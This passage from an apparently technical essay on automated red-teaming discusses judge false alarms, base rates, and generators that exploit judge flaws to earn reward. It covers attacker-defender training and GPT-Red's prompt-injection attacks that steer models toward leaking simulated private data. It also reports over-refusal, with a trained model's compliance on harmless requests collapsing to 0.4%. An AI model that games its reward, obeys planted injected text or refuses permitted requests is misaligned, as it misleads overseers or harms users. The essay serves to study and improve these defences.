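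The more often a method rescues valid tasks, the more strongly its failure on a task suggests that the task is invalid. In the example of 269 unsolved tasks, 74% are invalid. If a method rescues 30% of the valid tasks and none of the invalid ones, the invalid share of the remaining tasks rises only to 81%. If it rescues 90% of the valid tasks, the share rises to 97%. A developer could estimate a method's rescue rate by trying it on hard tasks that people have already checked.

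### When to retest discarded tasks

A task's record of failures goes out of date as solvers improve. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so the later model passed at least 74% of the tasks that the earlier one had failed. Some of those passes may have come from lenient tests, but a developer who had permanently discarded every task the earlier model failed would have lost many useful ones.

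It helps to record why each task was discarded. Tasks discarded after repeated failures are worth trying again, because those failures don't prove that a task is unsolvable the way a contradiction or a disproof does.

If the solver in the example improved until it matched the stronger one, eight attempts at each of the 269 unsolved tasks (2,152 in total) would recover about 65 tasks, or one for every 33 attempts. A second retest at the same level of ability would take about 1,630 attempts and could recover at most four more. Retesting therefore makes more sense after the solver has improved, particularly at related skills, than on a fixed schedule.

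A small sample can show whether a full retest is worthwhile. If the improved solver tried 27 of the 269 tasks eight times each, for a total of 216 attempts, it would almost certainly solve at least one. If it solved none, the developer could put off the full retest. A sample this small could miss a few newly solvable tasks, so the developer should draw a new sample for each check.

A solver's first success on a discarded task is worth checking before the task returns to the training pool. The solver may have learned the skill, but it may also have guessed, exploited a weak test or repeated a published solution it had memorized, as GPT-5.2 apparently did with `edit_only`. Testing the solver on new variants of the task would help rule out the other explanations. If it passes only the original, the task may still be faulty.

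## Red-team generators and unreliable failures

Unlike a task generator, a red-team generator searches for inputs on which a model, called the target, behaves badly, so that developers can correct the fault through training. The target might give dangerous instructions, for example, or leak private data. There is seldom a reference answer to check replies against, so another model, the judge, usually decides whether each reply is a failure. The generator earns reward when the judge flags a failure.

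In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) built the loop that later work extends. One language model wrote 500,000 questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a smaller classifier flagged 3.7% of the replies as offensive. After reinforcement learning, over 40% of the generator's questions drew flagged replies, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Perez and colleagues warn that if a classifier raises many false alarms, the replies it flags are only candidates for people or other classifiers to check.

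### What a flag can mean

| Cause of the flag | Running the input again | People who read the reply | Effect of training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable fault | Often fails | Agree that it is bad | Can remove the fault |
| Sampling accident | Rarely fails | Agree that it is bad | Small, as the target nearly always behaves well already |
| Judge's error | The judge often flags it again | Agree that it is harmless | Teaches the target to avoid harmless replies |
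| Disputed request | Varies | Disagree | Teaches the target one side of the dispute |

Accidents become common when a generator gets many attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss a study that reported an 89% success rate for one attack method and 31% for another. The first method had 392 attempts at each request and the second had one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent requests to a Llama model 50 times each without any attack method, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

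People can disagree about whether a request is prohibited in the first place. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten requests that another study had listed as prohibited political activity. They judged that answering one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that answering two clearly would not, and that the other seven were borderline. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview of red-teaming methods, notes that human panellists commonly disagree about what counts as a successful attack.

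### When false alarms outnumber failures

Suppose a target fails on 0.5% of inputs. The judge catches every failure but also flags 2% of harmless replies. Out of 10,000 inputs, 50 produce real failures and 9,950 produce harmless replies, of which the judge flags 199. So 199 of the 249 flags, or 80%, are false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula:

measured rate = share of failures caught × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

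Here the measured failure rate is 2.5%, five times the true rate. As training makes real failures rarer, a larger share of the judge's flags are false. If training cuts real failures to 0.05%, the judge still flags about 200 harmless replies for every five real failures, so 98% of its flags are false.

By the same formula, if the classifier in the 2022 experiment had missed nothing and had a false-alarm rate of only 2%, about 53% of its flags would have been false.

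Repeated attempts add to the problem. If false alarms are independent, a judge with a 2% false-alarm rate has a 64% chance of flagging a perfectly safe target at least once in 50 attempts.

### Optimising against the judge

So far the inputs have not depended on the judge. Training, however, pushes a generator towards whatever the judge flags, and false alarms tend to cluster. Suppose they all come from questions about safe doses of medicine, which make up 2% of the inputs, and the judge flags every answer to them. A generator that writes only these questions gets a reward of 1 without finding any fault, while one that finds a real fault appearing in 40% of attempts gets 0.4 on average. The reward therefore favours the false alarms over this real fault, much as a reward for failure favours mazes with a walled-in goal.

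*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind with judges of mathematics answers. The researchers altered one judge to accept every answer written without the usual box. The model began to exploit the flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. In another run against this judge, the model wrote only five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never began to exploit the flaw. A flaw that a model rarely triggers during training may therefore do little harm, but a wider search is more likely to find it.

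This complicates the usual remedy for repetition, which is to reward variety. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a generator trained with ordinary reinforcement learning overfits to the reward and repeats nearly the same attack. They give their generator many different goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for the judge, and add a reward for attacks that differ in style from its earlier ones. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) instead adds rewards for novel wording and less predictable output. None of these added rewards depends on whether a flag is correct, so a generator could also get them by finding many different errors in the judge.

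The separate questions may help more, because they tie the judge to the goal. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports more reward hacking when a generator was trained on one goal with a single automatic detector, which did not quite measure what the generator had been asked to do. The paper reports no significant examples when training used detailed instructions and a range of judge models. Adding a reward for variety helped some runs and made others collapse.

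### Training attacker and defender together

A generator that trains against a fixed target can keep using the same weakness, so several systems train the attacker and the target, called the defender, at the same time. *MAGIC* (2026) uses separate models for the two roles. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, which uses one model for both. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained only the attacker, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, but with joint training no tactic exceeded 30%.

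Liu and colleagues also prove that if the two roles reach an equilibrium, the defender gives a safe reply to every input. But "safe" means safe according to the reward model, so the theorem doesn't rule out harmful replies that the model wrongly rates as safe. They checked for such errors by training with a different classifier, which improved eight of 11 safety measures, and by using other judges for some of the tests. This is evidence against overfitting to one judge, though not against errors that the judges share.

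The reward can also go wrong even when the judge is accurate. In a zero-sum game, the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) points out that the attacker can then win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. Their method instead rewards the attacker for getting the defender to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one, so the attacker gains nothing from gibberish.

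They also had the judge compare two replies instead of scoring each one separately. Separate scoring produced better-looking training curves, but the curves weren't comparable because they came from different judges. The defender trained with separate scores was worse. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, attacks succeeded against it 14.1% of the time, compared with 4.7% for the defender trained with comparisons.

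The largest published system of this kind is OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI trained it mainly on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in an untrusted source, such as a web page, to take control of a model. Many of its goals are to make the target model take a specific action, such as sending simulated private data to an outside address. Programs and language models reject attacks that break the rules, and these attacks earn zero reward.

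Even programs that check exact rules have exploitable gaps. In one case, the defender had instructions to avoid certain symbols, and the attacker got it to give an ordinary reply that the checking program counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploited such ambiguous edge cases.

### What human checks have found

Judges seem most reliable when there is a record of what happened. The judge in *SynChain* (2026) used evidence such as logs and created files to decide whether attacks on computer-using agents had worked. People who did not know its verdicts checked 100 runs and agreed with it on 96. All four disagreements were false alarms by the judge.

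Judging text alone is harder. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), the judge matched the labels of two safety experts on 86.7% of 270 replies. The paper gives a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6%, but these are shares of all 270 replies. Its other figures imply that the judge flagged about 13% of the harmless replies and missed about 13% of the harmful ones. The judge's precision was still 94.4%, because over 70% of the replies were harmful. If the same judge screened inputs with a true failure rate of 0.5%, only about 3% of its flags would be correct.

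*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results, based on 6,642 human labels, with four judges on average only slightly better than chance at telling harmful replies from harmless ones. The sample included only replies that a fifth judge had already flagged, which left out most of the easy refusals. The result therefore applies to the replies that a red-team generator gets rewarded for, not to ordinary replies. In one comparison, the attack method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after a correction for false alarms. Human raters also did not find attacks more harmful as optimisation continued.

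A judge's error rate can change with the setting. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that developers adjusted until it agreed with human labels on 80% of 15 examples, but it agreed on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that changing only the style of replies could make a judge miss up to 24 percentage points more of the harmful ones.

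### Adversarial NLI

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) paid people to find a model's failures and paid others to confirm them. It used the same kind of task as SNLI, the collection of labelled sentence pairs. A writer received a short passage and a label, such as "contradicts", and had to write a sentence that fitted the label but fooled the model. Two other people then labelled the sentence without relying on the model, and a third broke ties. Writers earned a bonus, the equivalent of a red-team generator's reward, only if the sentence fooled the model and the checkers confirmed the label.

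| Round | Model's answer differed from the writer's label | Checkers confirmed the failure | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 62% |
| 2 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 49% |
| 3 | 17.47% | 8.60% | 49% |

Only about half of the apparent failures survived overall, although people had written all of them. The share fell after the first round, when a stronger model replaced the original, as expected from the base-rate calculation. But other things changed too, including the number of tries writers had.

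Nie and colleagues then trained models on equal amounts of confirmed and unconfirmed data. The confirmed failures were much more valuable, and in the later rounds models trained on unconfirmed examples did no better than chance. But an expert who reviewed 500 confirmed examples from each round still found 3–4% of them ambiguous or debatable.

### Repeats, second judges and samples

Running an input again separates repeatable faults from accidents. An input that fails half the time will almost certainly fail again within 20 attempts, while one that fails 1% of the time has an 18% chance of doing so. A rare failure can still matter, since a 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures in a million uses. But it needs a different response from a fault that an attacker can trigger at will. Wallace and colleagues average each attack's success over several trials. Repeats are less useful for catching judge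 errors, because a judge that misreads one harmless reply will often misread the next.

A second judge can remove these errors if it makes different ones. In the example with 249 flags, a second judge with an independent false-alarm rate of 2% would confirm about four of the 199 false alarms. If it also caught every real failure, 50 of the 54 remaining flags would be correct. If it instead repeated half of the first judge's false alarms, only a third of the remaining flags would be correct. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found some kinds of request on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) therefore combines a separate judge at test time with human evaluation.

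People need to read only a sample. If they checked 50 of the 249 flags at random, they would find about ten real failures, enough to show that most flags were false. They also need to sample the replies that the judge passed. If they found no failures in 100 of those, up to 3% of all the passed replies could still be failures. That would be nearly 300 missed failures, more than the total number of flags. When several careful readers disagree about a reply, more readers may not settle it, and the developer has to decide what the policy should be before training on that case.

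### Retraining as a test

Training can show whether the target could unlearn a confirmed failure. The developer trains the target on some of the failures, then tests it on new inputs of the same kind and on harmless requests that resemble them. If the failures stop and the target still answers the harmless requests, training has fixed the fault. A lower flag rate alone doesn't show this, because a target that refuses everything is rarely flagged. Training on false alarms can also lower the rate by teaching the target to avoid harmless replies that the judge wrongly flags.

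Liu and colleagues tested a rival method that nearly eliminated harmful replies from a Llama model, but the model's compliance with harmless requests on the XSTest benchmark fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. Self-RedTeam reduced the success rate of HarmBench attacks by less, from 25.9% to 14.4%, but was more useful because the model still complied with about 95% of harmless requests.

Testing a model on one set of harmless requests may not reveal that training has made it refuse others. After the joint training that Paulus and colleagues used, a Llama model complied with 88.0% of the harmless requests in XSTest, up from 84.4%. But its compliance fell from 98.8% to 69.9% on harmless requests in WildJailbreak that are worded to look like attacks.

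In prompt injection, the harmless request is part of the same test, because the defender should ignore the injected text and finish the user's task. Wallace and colleagues reward it for doing both. After they added GPT-Red's attacks to GPT-5.6's training, new GPT-Red attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time in a setting kept out of training. On a separate set of human-written attacks, the grader recorded one success against GPT-5.6, but a person who read the reply found that the grader was wrong.
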